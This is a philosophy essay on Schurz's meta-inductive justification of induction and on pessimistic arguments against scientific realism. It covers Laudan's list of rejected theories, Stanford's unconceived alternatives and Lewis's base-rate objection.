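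Many standard methods, they point out, need a model as well as data. The model is a set of hypotheses that the user chooses for the problem at hand, and we can reasonably ask that a method do as well as possible relative to that model. On this view, cross-validation is better than its opposite because it makes good use of whatever options the user gives it. The same is true of exponential weighting, with the pool in place of the model.

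## Does the optimality of meta-induction justify ordinary induction?

Hume asked what reason we have to expect that the next loaf of bread will nourish us. Even a perfect defence of meta-induction answers him only if it also gives us such a reason. Schurz thinks it does, and his argument repairs an older one by the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

### Reichenbach's argument and the clairvoyant

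Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show in advance that induction will succeed. In 1938 he compared the inductivist to a gravely ill man whose doctor does not know whether an operation will save him, but knows that nothing else could. The man has good reason to have the operation.

To show that induction is in the same position, Reichenbach reduced it to a single rule, which philosophers call the straight rule. If it has rained on 30 of the first 100 days, the rule estimates that 30% of all days are rainy, and it revises the estimate as more days pass. There are then two cases:

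- The share of rainy days eventually settles at some value. The rule finds this value, because its estimate is simply the share so far.
- The share never settles. There is no value to find, so every method fails.

Reichenbach concluded that induction succeeds if any method does.

Sterkenburg finds several weak points in this argument, but the second case is the decisive one. Suppose it rains for one day, stays dry for two, rains for four, stays dry for eight, and so on, with each spell twice as long as the last. The share of rainy days keeps swinging between one third and about two thirds. Yet this weather is easy to predict. Someone who always expects tomorrow to be like today is wrong only when a spell ends, which happens nine times in the first thousand days. A clairvoyant could predict the weather even if it followed no pattern.

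Reichenbach's answer to the clairvoyant was that if her predictions keep coming true, an inductivist will infer from her record that they will continue to, and so will trust her. But he never showed that an inductivist could do as well as the clairvoyant in this way, and his rule now gives two different answers about tomorrow. If half the days so far have been rainy, applying the rule to the weather gives a 50% share of rain, while applying it to the clairvoyant's perfect record implies that her forecast of rain is almost certainly right.

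Briesen (*In Defence of Science*) argues that there are two workable ways to complete Reichenbach's answer, one of which leads to meta-induction. Schurz separates the two levels by putting the straight rule in the candidate pool alongside the clairvoyant, so that the meta-inductivist only decides how much weight each gets. The regret bound then provides the proof Reichenbach lacked that a meta-inductivist who can hear a clairvoyant's forecasts will do as well as the clairvoyant in the long run. But this proves only that meta-induction is optimal. Ordinary induction is now one of the methods in the pool, and the clairvoyant may beat it.

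### The two steps

Schurz therefore needs a second step to get back to ordinary induction. The whole argument runs as follows:

1. We are justified in using a prediction method if it is optimal among the methods available to us.
2. Meta-induction is optimal in this sense, whatever the events turn out to be.
3. So we are justified in using meta-induction.
4. Object-inductive methods have so far predicted better than non-inductive ones.
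5. Meta-induction therefore favours object-inductive methods at present.
6. So we are justified in favouring object-inductive methods now.

The first three lines form the first step, which is a priori, meaning it does not depend on observation. The second step is a posteriori because line 4 is a claim about what has happened. Kabir Bakshi's *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* quotes Schurz's fuller version of line 4, that in many fields some inductive method has done significantly better than every non-inductive one, and that the reverse has not been true in any field.

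Schurz denies that the argument is circular, even though line 4 sounds like the naive reply to Hume, because the step from the past record to a policy for the future relies on the theorem about meta-induction instead of on ordinary induction. A counter-inductivist cannot copy this argument, because she would need to prove that following the methods with the worst records is optimal, and it isn't. If one forecaster always predicts rain, another always predicts a dry day, and it rains every day, she will soon follow the second forecaster and be wrong every day from then on.

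Some critics object to line 1 because showing that a method is the best available gives no reason to think its predictions are likely to be true. They conclude that the justification is merely practical. Sterkenburg disagrees, since the aim is accurate prediction, and a guarantee of success whenever success is possible seems relevant to that aim. But he adds that a guarantee for the long run alone would be too weak, since it would allow any prediction about tomorrow.

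The short-run bounds rule out long stretches of arbitrary prediction, but they do not quite settle what to predict tomorrow. A single odd prediction loses at most one point, which a bound of 34 points over 1,000 rounds allows. Sterkenburg thinks the remaining doubt disappears if science is so far ahead that all the optimal rules give nearly the same prediction.

### How large a lead science needs

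Even if the meta-inductivist gives science more weight than any other method, her prediction may be nothing like the scientists'. Suppose that science competes with 99 other methods, that all of the others have equal records, and that 1,000 rounds have passed. Today science gives rain a probability of 0.1, while all the others say 0.9. With exponential weights and Schurz's learning rate, her prediction depends on how far science is ahead of each rival in total loss:

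| Lead of science over each rival | Weight of science | Her prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 9% | 0.83 |
| 24 points | 50% | 0.50 |
| 48 points | 99% | 0.11 |

With a lead of 12 points, science has ten times the weight of any single rival, yet she sides with the rivals. Sterkenburg concludes that line 4 requires much more than science having the best record. Its lead must be so large that following meta-induction is almost the same as following science, and he suspects that this may be too strong a claim.

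In many subjects, a lead of 48 points in 1,000 rounds, or 0.048 per round, is not large. A weather forecaster who loses 0.3 a day has more than four times that lead over someone who always says 0.5. But as Bakshi notes, induction gives little useful guidance about stock prices. Schurz allows for this by concluding that we may favour inductive methods to the extent that they have done better. The argument therefore has to be made field by field, and in some fields it supports very little.

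Line 4 also assumes that we can tell which methods are inductive. Schurz says he needs no sharp definition of induction. Sterkenburg takes ordinary induction to be the scientific method, whose rivals include horoscopes and demagogues' forecasts, and argues that only the method's success matters, not exactly what it consists in. Bakshi objects that nobody can check a method's record without first specifying the method.

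Schurz and Thorn had hoped to take an answer from the philosopher John Norton, who thinks that facts about a particular subject, rather than general rules, make an inductive inference good. Bakshi replies that the two theories can conflict. Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. This was a good inference on Norton's theory, because it rested on a known principle about crystals. But this kind of inference did not yet have an outstanding record, so meta-induction would not have favoured it. Schurz could answer that Curie was using an older and broader method, reasoning from one chemical to a similar one, which did have a good record. The verdict then depends on how broadly we describe the method, which the theorem does not settle.

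### Only for now?

Sterkenburg argues that if science has a large enough lead, we are justified in following its current prediction. This doesn't justify always following science, because science might start to fail next year while some rival succeeds, and meta-induction would then favour the rival. He still considers the result important, since people mostly want to know whether to trust science today.

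"For now" can cover more than one day. A lead can shrink by at most one point a day, so a lead of 48 points would take 36 days to shrink to 12 even if science were completely wrong every day and a rival completely right.

Schurz finds two objections in Sterkenburg's phrase. The first is that new evidence could overturn the justification. Schurz accepts this but says the same is true of every scientific theory, so it is no special weakness of his argument. This seems right, because further experience could overturn any justification that rests on experience. The second objection is that meta-induction recommends only a prediction about the next event, while science also makes general claims. Schurz takes this one much more seriously, and his answer comes at the end of this section.

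### The lucky coin

Leah Henderson, a philosopher of science, argues that the second step fails even for a single prediction. When science has nearly all the weight, its prediction almost coincides with the meta-inductivist's. Henderson denies that this agreement justifies using the scientists' method. Suppose someone forecasts the weather by tossing a coin, and today the coin gives the same forecast as careful scientific reasoning. Nobody would call coin tossing a justified method today, because the agreement was luck.

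Henderson allows that justification can pass from one method to another if there is good reason to expect them to agree. A rough calculation, for example, may inherit its justification from the exact one it simplifies. But she thinks that meta-induction succeeds by exploiting the success of methods such as science, whereas science succeeds, when it does, because of how the world is. On her view, justification could therefore pass from science to meta-induction, but not from meta-induction to science.

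Schurz replied in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction* (2023). He agrees that the condition Henderson attributes to him, that close agreement is enough to transfer justification, is too strong to be plausible. But he says he does not need it, because a much weaker and highly plausible condition is sufficient.

Science differs from the coin in a way that helps him. The meta-inductivist agrees with science because she has given it 99% of the weight for its past success, and she can know before hearing today's forecast that she will agree with it. Someone who relies on science for this reason is not just lucky. But her justification comes from the meta-inductive reasoning, which gives no support to a person who projects past patterns without ever considering the alternatives. Henderson can therefore accept that it is reasonable to act on the scientists' forecast, which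 is all someone needs to know to decide whether to eat the bread, and still deny that the argument has shown induction to be a good method in its own right.

Bakshi rejects even the claim about today, for a different reason. Goodman-type methods that have not yet reversed have the same track record as induction, so meta-induction cannot favour induction over them. Schurz would exclude them from the pool because they are more complex. Bakshi answers that preferring simple methods amounts to assuming that the world is simple, which is an inductive assumption. This is a serious problem for the second step, because the theorem holds for any finite pool and so gives no reason to exclude these methods. Schurz does not seem to have published a reply to Bakshi's paper.

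### Do people reason this way?

Tomoji Shogenji objects that meta-induction differs from the practice it is supposed to justify. Someone who has seen only black ravens expects the next one to be black without averaging the predictions of several methods. If meta-induction is the method we are justified in using, it is unclear whether we should give up our ordinary inductive habits.

Schurz replies that this is true only of the simplest cases. People often weigh two doctors' differing opinions against each other, and scientists carry out meta-analyses, in which they convert the results of many studies to a common scale and combine them. The doctors are a good example, but meta-analysis is a weaker one, because researchers usually weight a study by its size or precision instead of by how often its authors have been right. But Schurz does not need to show that people already use his method.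 If science has nearly all the weight, a meta-inductivist who has seen only black ravens will predict that the next one is black, as everyone else does.

Shogenji also sees a tension in Schurz's use of scepticism. If sceptical arguments show that we cannot prove induction reliable, they should also cast doubt on the claim that induction's record favours it. If we can answer them, we might be able to defend induction directly, without meta-induction. Schurz says that his sceptical arguments concern only what we can prove in advance, whereas line 4 rests on experience. Shogenji's direct defence is that induction does better than a forecaster who always says 0.5. Schurz rejects this because induction does worse on some sequences.

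### Who keeps the record?

Line 4 is a historical claim, and the philosopher Brian Pitts points out that much of humanity might dispute it. Hardly anyone rejects induction altogether, so its real competitors are hybrid methods, in which people use induction nearly all the time but trust a prophet or an oracle on a few occasions. These people presumably believe that their methods have worked.

Some of them even argued as meta-inductivists. Herodotus tells how King Croesus of Lydia tested several oracles by having his messengers ask them, a hundred days after leaving him, what he was doing at that moment. The oracle at Delphi correctly answered that he was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze cauldron, so he consulted it about a war with Persia. In the Hebrew Bible, God complains that the Israelites doubt his promise of Canaan despite the signs he has given them. Pitts takes this as an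 appeal to a track record too.

Schurz agrees that this is meta-inductive reasoning and says that Croesus's test would confirm the oracle's powers if the story were true, but he doubts that it is. He accepts a report into the record only if it describes the event in terms that anyone can check by observation and several independent observers or sources support it. If the event is repeatable, others should also have repeated it. He knows of no miracle report that meets these standards, since the surviving accounts mostly come from writers who copied and embellished earlier ones. Different religions also report miracles in support of incompatible doctrines.

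Pitts suspects that this sifting of the evidence already relies on induction. How much testimony should convince us depends on how probable the event was beforehand. Suppose that ten independent witnesses report a resurrection, and that each has a 60% chance of being right about such a matter. If we start at even odds, their agreement makes the resurrection 98% probable. If we start at one in a million, it becomes only about 0.006% probable. The lower figure is sensible for someone who has learned by induction from experience that dead people do not come back to life.

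Schurz's own arguments do not entirely avoid this difficulty. He says that most religious stories have turned out to be false, and infers that an untested one is probably false too. The inference is reasonable, but it is an ordinary induction, and he uses it to establish the track record that is supposed to justify ordinary induction.

He could avoid most of this by relying on tests that anyone can run today. Rival forecasters commit to their predictions in advance, as the oracles did, and supporters of both sides watch the results. This avoids having to reconstruct the distant past, although people still have to trust the written results. Such tests are decisive against an astrologer who publishes a forecast every week, but of little use against a prophet who makes three predictions in a lifetime, because even a genuine clairvoyant would gain little weight from three successes. Line 4 is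 therefore well supported against methods that predict often and in public, and much less so against claims about rare exceptions.

### From the next event to general laws

The remaining objection was that meta-induction only recommends predictions about the next event. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, Schurz tries to extend the argument to general claims, starting with the claim that events of some kind have a stable probability.

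He expresses this through exchangeability. Probabilities are exchangeable if they depend only on how often an event has occurred, not on the order or the dates. After two rainy days out of three, Laplace's rule gives every unobserved day a 60% chance of rain, whether that day is tomorrow or next year, and no matter which of the three days was dry.

Schurz first has to show how a reason to use a method bears on what to believe. The best available method may be barely better than guessing, and then a sensible person uses it without believing its forecasts. Schurz therefore turns to probabilities. A person deciding whether to take an umbrella has to act as if rain had some probability. If one set of probabilities is the best available according to meta-induction, he thinks it is rational for her to adopt them as her degrees of belief.

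She may then believe that the events have a stable probability if three conditions hold:

1. Whenever people have applied meta-induction to events of this kind, the combined probabilities have been at least roughly exchangeable.
2. They have done so many times, with different sequences and with forecasts for both the near and the distant future.
3. The pool contains a basic inductive rule such as the straight rule and, for each possible outcome, a method that always gives that outcome a high probability.

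The third condition is meant to reveal hidden changes. Suppose the chance of a tornado in a given season is 0.1 now but will rise to 0.9 in fifty seasons. The straight rule would project the low figure onto all later seasons. The method that always expects a tornado does badly in forecasts for next season but well in forecasts for sixty seasons ahead, so its weight depends on how far ahead it is forecasting. The combined probabilities then differ between the near and the distant future, which shows that they are not exchangeable.

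Schurz argues that the second condition doesn't require waiting for centuries, because a forecast can be about a past event, as long as nobody used that event in designing the method. For example, scientists can test a method on ice ages, which come about 100,000 years apart, because they can work out how warm the Earth once was from the oxygen in old layers of Greenland ice.

Schurz concludes that if all three conditions hold, we are justified in believing that the events have a stable probability, and we can estimate it. Applying the same procedure to success rates gives an empirical estimate of how reliable a method is.

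The extension shows that meta-induction can recommend forecasts about the distant future as well as about tomorrow, but the guarantee is weaker for distant forecasts. A forecaster who looks fifty years ahead has to make fifty yearly forecasts before she learns how the first one turned out. She can treat them as fifty separate games and play each in turn. After 1,000 years each game has had only twenty rounds, so with ten methods the bound on her average regret is 0.24, compared with 0.03 for forecasts one year ahead.

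All the tests also lie in the past, even those that span 100,000 years. A method that reverses its predictions next January passes every one of them, and if it is in the pool, the combined probabilities for next year will not match those for this year. Schurz argues that people cannot keep inventing exceptions for every untested sequence, because the methods would become too complicated to use. That is plausible for a long list of exceptions, but a single reversal date takes only one sentence to state.

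Schurz himself adds that meta-induction can support only weak generalisations, meaning those limited to the period over which we can assess predictions. "All ravens are black" is weak, since biologists know that a mutation could change the colour and are speaking of perhaps the next thousand or ten thousand years. "Salt dissolves in water" is strong, because chemists mean that it will always be true. Meta-induction cannot show that a strong generalisation is probably true, because every observation so far fits "always" and "for the next ten thousand years" equally well.

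Schurz thinks scientists accept the strong version because they regard it as a law of nature that explains why the regularity has held so far. This reasoning is an inference to the best explanation, the same kind realists use when they argue from the success of science to the truth of its theories. Schurz considers such inferences harder to justify than induction, and says they need principles that meta-induction cannot provide.

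## How does the record of rejected theories become an argument against realism?

Pessimists answer the no-miracles argument with cases in which a theory succeeded even though the things it posited did not exist. Philosophers have built several arguments on these cases, and the arguments differ in what they would prove and what evidence they need.

### From the "bankruptcy of science" to Putnam

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the pessimistic argument to a dispute between writers and scientists in 1890s Paris over whether science was bankrupt. The Russian novelist Leo Tolstoy wrote in 1893 that every year brings new discoveries that even their promoters later admit to be ridiculous mistakes. He concluded that later generations would also dismiss some of the science of his day, since nobody had a right to assume that his century was an exception.

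In 1889 the French critic Ferdinand Brunetière asked whether people would soon forget natural selection, as they had forgotten Descartes's vortices, the whirling matter that was supposed to carry the planets. Natural selection has lasted, so his example now counts against his suggestion.

The physiologist Charles Richet replied with an induction of his own. In 1823 two scientists were almost certain that nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of blood, now called haemoglobin. Forty years later, researchers had isolated and analysed it. Richet inferred that it is unreasonable to say that we will never answer a given scientific question. But he also said that science deals only with phenomena and that the inner nature of things escapes us, which concedes most of the case for pessimism about theoretical posits. Henri Poincaré and Ludwig Boltzmann instead defended science by pointing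 to parts of old theories that survive in new ones.

The dispute died down in the early twentieth century, when experiments by the physicist Jean Perrin helped convince leading sceptics that atoms exist. Philosophers took up the argument again in the 1970s.

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, proposed in 1976 a "principle of no privilege", according to which our own theories are as open to radical change as past theories were. Theories from different periods conflict about what the world is made of, so at most one of them can be true. Hesse used the principle to conclude that none is, because if no period is privileged, we have to treat all their theories alike. She admitted that the principle itself rests on an induction from history.

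Putnam's "disastrous" meta-induction of 1978 concerns reference, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. He feared that "electron" might turn out to refer to nothing, as "caloric" had. His remedy was a causal theory of reference, on which a term refers to whatever causes the phenomena that led people to introduce it. Scientists with very different theories of electricity can then all be talking about the same thing. But this theory makes reference too easy. Something causes bodies to warm up, so "caloric" would refer after all, and hardly anyone could ever be wrong about what exists.

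William Newton-Smith accepted much of the pessimist's case in 1981. He thought history gives us reason to expect that any theory will be found false within about 200 years. But he argued that science can get nearer to the truth, because newer theories predict better than older ones, and this would be mystifying if they did not also capture more of the truth. His defence depends entirely on the link between success and closeness to the truth, which Larry Laudan attacked in the same year.

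### What Laudan argued

In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) accepts realists' claim that realism is a scientific hypothesis and tests it against the history of science.

Laudan deliberately uses a loose notion of success. He counts a theory as successful if it has helped to explain many different things and has led to confirmed predictions. He thought a stricter standard would hurt the realists, because much of science would fail it and leave them little success to explain. He borrows a generous standard of reference from Putnam, under which a term refers if something exists that approximately fits the theory's description, even if the theory is wrong about many details. By this standard "phlogiston" and "ether" do not refer, but John Dalton's "atom" does, even though Dalton made many false claims about atoms.

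Laudan first argues that a theory can be unsuccessful even if its terms refer to things that exist. Eighteenth-century chemists had an atomic theory, but it worked so badly that most of them gave it up. Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move was unsuccessful for some thirty years, until geologists accepted a heavily modified version in the 1960s. Both theories were about things that exist, so reference alone cannot explain why a theory works.

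He then argues that a theory's success does not show that its terms refer to real things, and his best evidence comes from the physics of the 1830s and 1840s. Physicists used the optical ether to explain reflection, refraction, interference and polarisation. Augustin Fresnel's theory of light waves in the ether even implied that there should be a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a circular disc, and experimenters found it. James Clerk Maxwell considered the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Atomic theories of the time had a much poorer record. A realist in 1840 who chose what to believe in by its success would have chosen the ether over atoms.

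Laudan adds a list of twelve theories that were once successful but had central terms that, as we now believe, referred to nothing:

| Theory | What its supporters believed |
|---|---|
| Crystalline spheres | Transparent spheres carry the planets |
| Humoral medicine | Health depends on a balance of four bodily fluids |
| Effluvial theory of static electricity | Electrified bodies give off a fine material that attracts other bodies |
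| Catastrophist geology | A universal flood shaped the Earth's surface |
| Phlogiston chemistry | Burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston |
| Caloric theory of heat | Heat is a weightless fluid |
| Vibratory theory of heat | Heat consists of vibrations, in some versions of an ether |
| Vital force physiology | A special force distinguishes living from dead matter |
| Electromagnetic ether | A medium carries electric and magnetic effects |
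| Optical ether | A medium carries waves of light |
| Circular inertia | A body left to itself can keep moving in a circle |
| Spontaneous generation | Living things can arise from non-living matter |

Laudan assumes, and expects realists to agree, that a theory is not even approximately true if its central terms refer to nothing. If there were nothing like genes, for example, no genetic theory could be close to the truth. On this assumption, all twelve theories were successful without being approximately true.

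Some of his other cases do not need the principle. Before the 1960s, most geologists believed that continents do not move sideways. Their field was successful and their terms referred, since continents exist, but hardly anyone would now call that belief nearly true.

The theories on the list differ in predictive success. Fresnel's bright spot was a precise and surprising prediction, and nothing comparable supports the theory of the four humours. A realist who counts only theories that made impressive predictions can easily exclude several of the twelve, but not the optical ether.

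### Six to one

After the list, Laudan makes the paper's most famous claim, that for every highly successful past theory whose terms refer, one could find half a dozen once successful theories whose terms largely do not. Taken literally, this means that about 86% of successful past theories were about things that do not exist.

Laudan guessed the ratio without counting theories, so an argument that needs a real proportion cannot rely on it. He introduces it with "I daresay", and says earlier in the paper that a proper test would require a much more extensive search of the historical record than he could carry out there. He names twelve failures but gives no matching list of successful theories whose terms do refer. He also does not explain how to count theories. His list has separate entries for the optical and the electromagnetic ether, but someone else might count the ether once, or count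 every physicist's version of it.

### The replies Laudan expected

Realists often limit their claim to the "mature" sciences, which would remove humoral medicine and the crystalline spheres from the list. Laudan has two objections. Some realists define a mature science as one in which new theories preserve the old ones as special cases, which makes it true by definition that mature sciences preserve their theories. If realists define maturity in some other way, the ether theories stay on the list, because nineteenth-century physics was mature if any science was.

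A realist could also say that only some of a successful theory's central terms have to refer. Laudan warns that this is a substantial concession. If success supports only some parts of a theory, the realist can no longer infer directly from the success of today's physics that everything it posits exists. Many later realists have accepted this concession and tried to say which parts deserve belief.

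Laudan's last objection does not depend on the historical cases. Anti-realists doubt that explaining the facts is enough to make a scientific theory credible, so they have no reason to believe realism merely because it would explain the success of science. Realists themselves usually want a scientific theory to predict something new before they believe it, and Laudan knew of no new prediction that anyone had drawn from realism.

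He says he has shown only that realists have yet to make their case, and has not refuted realism in principle. He does not conclude that today's theories are probably false, and he does not use the phrase "pessimistic induction".

### From past falsity to present falsity

Many philosophers nevertheless read him as making an induction:

1. Most successful theories of the past were false.
2. Today's successful theories do not differ from them in any way that bears on their truth.
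3. Therefore, today's successful theories are probably false.

Here "false" has to mean not even approximately true.

This argument would prove the most and needs the most evidence. To count successful theories, its defender needs a rule for telling one theory from another. She also has to show that the cases are a fair sample, and defend the second premise against the reply that general relativity has far better evidence behind it than the crystalline spheres ever had. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, makes explicit that the premise also has to rule out any sign of truth other than success.

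Saatsi adds that the conclusion is about whether today's theories are false, not whether scientists will replace them. A false theory may stay in the textbooks for ever because nobody finds a better one, so the prediction that today's theories will be replaced is a further claim that needs its own support.

The first premise is also odd, because we call caloric theory false on the basis of the modern theory of heat, which we should doubt if the conclusion is right. Hesse's point about conflict partly solves this problem. Suppose that physicists have held seven mutually incompatible theories of light. At most one is true, so we can know that at least six are false without trusting any of them. But ours, the seventh, might be the true one. To argue that it probably isn't, the pessimist again needs the premise that the present is not special.

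### Removing the warrant

Another way to use the cases is as a reductio, an argument that assumes an opponent's claim and derives a contradiction from it. The philosopher Stathis Psillos reconstructed Laudan's argument in this form in 1996. In Saatsi's version it runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that success is a reliable test of truth.
2. Then most of today's successful theories are true.
3. Then most past theories are false, because they differ significantly from today's.
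4. But many of those past theories were successful.
5. Therefore, success is not a reliable test of truth.

The pessimist no longer has to trust modern science to attack it, because the realist supplies the assumption that today's theories are true. The conclusion is also weaker, since, as Saatsi points out, it could hold even if every current theory were likely to be true. The realist loses her reason for thinking they are, and without another reason she should suspend judgement.

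The third and fourth steps need support from the evidence. The third requires a real conflict between old and new theories, and most realists dispute it. Psillos himself argues that the old theories succeeded because of parts that later scientists kept, in which case those theories may have been approximately true. The fourth requires enough successful but false theories to make success look like an unreliable test of truth. Twelve may not be enough, because even a good test gives some wrong results. If true theories were once very rare, most successful theories could have been false even though success was a good test.

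The reductio is the better argument for a pessimist who has case studies but no complete count of theories. It also challenges the disputed claim that success is evidence of truth.

### One counterexample

If realists claim that a theory cannot succeed without being approximately true, a single case is enough to refute them:

1. If success required approximate truth, every successful theory would be approximately true.
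2. At least one successful theory was not approximately true.
3. Therefore, success does not require approximate truth.

K. Brad Wray reads Laudan in this way, and Timothy Lyons defends a similar argument of his own. Such an argument needs no ratio or sample, but in the case it cites, the success must be impressive, the theory must be badly wrong, and the false part must have contributed to that success.

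One candidate, from a list Peter Vickers compiled in 2013, is Arnold Sommerfeld's calculation of the fine structure of hydrogen, the tiny splitting of its spectral lines. In 1916 Sommerfeld obtained the right formula by assuming that electrons travel round the nucleus in definite elliptical orbits. Physicists no longer believe in such orbits, and they now explain the splitting partly by the electron's spin, which was unknown at the time.

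The argument is valid, but it refutes a claim that few realists hold. Moti Mizrahi compares success as a sign of truth to flying as a sign that an animal is a bird. Flying is a good sign, even though kiwis don't fly and bats do. Likewise, a realist who says that success makes truth probable can accept a few exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, history isn't essential to the argument, since a present-day counterexample would refute the claim equally well.

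Lyons replies that further cases make the second premise more secure. They also count against the no-miracles argument. If the success of a false theory would be a miracle, every well-documented case is a miracle that the realist has to explain. She can attribute one or two to luck, but probably not twenty. How many she can explain this way depends on how many false theories scientists have tried, since a few out of thousands are likely to succeed by chance. So the counterexamples refute the strict claim on their own, but anyone who uses them against the more plausible claim about probability has to return to statistics.

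Laudan's text fits the two weaker arguments better than the induction. He writes that cases of this kind and frequency should make realists hesitate to infer truth from success. Oliveira (2014), in *Algumas razões para levar a sério a metaindução pessimista*, thinks that even the reductio reads too much into the text, and that Laudan issued a sceptical challenge to realists to show that success indicates truth. This reading matches Laudan's modest conclusion. But the strength of the challenge depends on the cases, so realists can still answer it by explaining them away.

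### The theories nobody had thought of

These arguments all concern what happened to past theories. The American philosopher Kyle Stanford instead asks, most fully in his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), how good scientists are at thinking of alternatives. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, but this works only if they haven't overlooked another theory that could be true. Stanford thinks that scientists who study things remote from observation have regularly overlooked such theories.

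The worry is much older than his book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that, besides the hypotheses we have, there are "probably a thousand more which are equally possible" but that our minds are not fit to conceive. The French physicist Pierre Duhem similarly argued that even if an experiment proved that light does not consist of particles, it would not show that light is a wave, because light might be something nobody has imagined. Physicists later adopted a theory in which light is neither a stream of ordinary particles nor an ordinary wave.

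Many philosophers had tried to show that every theory has a rival with exactly the same predictions, so that no evidence could ever decide between them. Newton's physics is the standard example. It makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving steadily in one direction. Stanford (2001), in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, considers convincing examples too rare to support a general conclusion. He needs only rivals that the evidence available at the time supports equally well. Later evidence may decide between them, as long as scientists are in the same position again with their next theory. His argument then runs as follows:

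1. Scientists have often accepted a fundamental theory after ruling out the rivals they had thought of.
2. They have repeatedly failed to think of other theories that the evidence supported equally well and that later scientists accepted.
3. Today's scientists are probably in the same position.
4. Therefore, ruling out the known rivals is not enough reason to believe today's fundamental theories.

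Stanford's argument is still an induction from the past, but it uses different evidence. He has to show that the later theory fitted the old evidence just as well, and that nobody had considered it at the time. This gives him an answer to realists who say that today's theories are much better than caloric theory. Theories may have improved, but it does not follow that scientists have become better at imagining alternatives.

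### Darwin's gemmules

In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Stanford uses a theory of heredity as his example. Charles Darwin proposed in 1868 that all parts of the body shed minute granules, which he called gemmules (Darwin Correspondence Project). He thought they spread through the body, collected in the reproductive organs, and grew in the offspring into parts like those they came from. On this theory, a father's nose helps cause his daughter's nose because it sheds the gemmules from which hers develops.

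The alternative is that the two noses have a common cause. Father and daughter both developed from hereditary material that passes down the generations, and his nose contributed nothing to hers. This is much closer to what biologists believe today. The two theories differ on whether changes to a parent's body can be inherited. If a blacksmith builds up his arms by hard work, his children could inherit the effect under Darwin's theory but not under a pure common-cause theory.

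According to Stanford, the evidence of the time supported a common-cause theory equally well, but Darwin did not consider one and did not grasp the idea even when his cousin Francis Galton suggested it. Galton later developed a theory in which some of the hereditary elements in the fertilised egg form the body and the rest pass to the next generation. Stanford argues that Galton, and after him the German biologist August Weismann, also overlooked further alternatives.

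The case shows that a brilliant scientist can miss a serious alternative. It is weaker as evidence that realists would have believed the wrong theory, because Darwin himself called pangenesis a "provisional hypothesis". *Presume It Not* develops this objection, arguing that biologists have long known that it is risky to accept a theory merely because it explains the facts best. But Galton was less cautious, writing in *A Theory of Heredity* that "we may therefore rest assured" that the hypothesis of organic units, on which Darwin had built his theory, must lie at the foundation of the science of heredity.

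Galton worked out his alternative within about ten years of Darwin's book, so although Darwin had failed to think of it, the scientific community as a whole did not overlook it for long.

### How often do serious rivals stay hidden?

Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, argues that the chance that a theory has an undiscovered rival depends on how scientists organise their work and how long ago the theory appeared. Suppose, for example, that there is a 50% chance that a new theory has a serious rival nobody has thought of, and that a large, competitive community has an 80% chance of finding such a rival within thirty years if it exists. If thirty years pass and nobody has found one, the chance that one exists falls to about 17%. If a small community that discourages dissent had only a 20% chance of finding it, the figure would fall only to about 44%.

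This is a good reply to any claim that all theories are equally at risk. It does not show that the risk is small for a particular theory, because that depends on our estimate of how good scientists are at finding rivals, and Stanford's cases are part of the evidence for that estimate. For example, Newton's theory of gravity stood for more than two centuries before Einstein produced the rival that replaced it.

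Other critics attribute past failures to circumstances, such as what a scientist had been taught or which questions seemed important at the time. In *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, Sample takes these critics seriously and asks what scientists owe to inquiry, including whether they have a duty to look for serious alternatives they might otherwise overlook. That question is useful for researchers, but explaining why Darwin missed an alternative helps realists only if today's scientists are free of similar limitations.

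Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, grants nearly everything that Stanford says about history but thinks the argument changes little. Chakravartty accepts that scientists fail to think of the theories that will replace theirs, but argues that realism depends on whether those later theories keep important parts of the present ones. If they do, a realist can believe those parts today without knowing what the next theory will be. The same reply answers the older argument from false theories, so Chakravartty calls Stanford's argument a "novel red herring".

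He is right that the reply would work against both arguments, but realists still have to identify in advance which parts of a theory will last. Until they do, Stanford gives them a reason for caution that the list of rejected theories does not, because he explains why well-supported theories keep turning out to be wrong. Magnus (2009) defends Stanford on this point but doubts that it leads to a general anti-realism. He thinks the best account of science will be anti-realist in some respects and about some theories. The case for doubt is strongest where scientists rely mainly on an argument by elimination, as Darwin did when he wrote about particles that nobody had detected.

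## Is the pessimistic argument a statistical mistake?

Realists usually answer the pessimist by arguing that a theory on Laudan's list was never very successful, or that it was closer to the truth than he allowed. Peter Lewis (2001) argued in *Why the Pessimistic Induction Is a Fallacy* that the pessimist's conclusion would not follow even if she were right about every case. Marc Lange added a different statistical objection a year later. Both objections identify real gaps in the pessimist's argument, but Lewis's also threatens the no-miracles argument.

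### Success as a test for truth

Lewis treats success as a test for truth, much as a blood test is a test for a disease. A false theory that succeeds is a false positive, and a true theory that fails is a false negative. A test is reliable if both error rates are low. The false-positive rate is the share of false theories that succeed, which is easy to confuse with the share of successful theories that are false.

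The two can be far apart, as these invented figures show. Suppose scientists of the past proposed 1,000 theories and scientists today have proposed another 1,000. In both periods, 95% of true theories and 5% of false ones succeed, so success is an equally good test of truth. The only difference is that 10 of the past theories were true, compared with 500 of today's.

| | True theories | True and successful | False theories | False and successful | Share of successful theories that are false |
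|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 10 | 9.5 | 990 | 49.5 | 84% |
| Today | 500 | 475 | 500 | 25 | 5% |

A historian who looked only at successful past theories would find about five false ones for every true one, close to Laudan's guess of six to one. Yet a realist who trusted today's successful theories would be right 95% of the time.

Even a mediocre test can produce Laudan's ratio of six successful false theories to every successful true one. Worrall's *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism* repeats Lewis's own figures, which give exactly that ratio: one theory in 25 is true, a fifth of false theories pass the test, and a fifth of true ones fail it.

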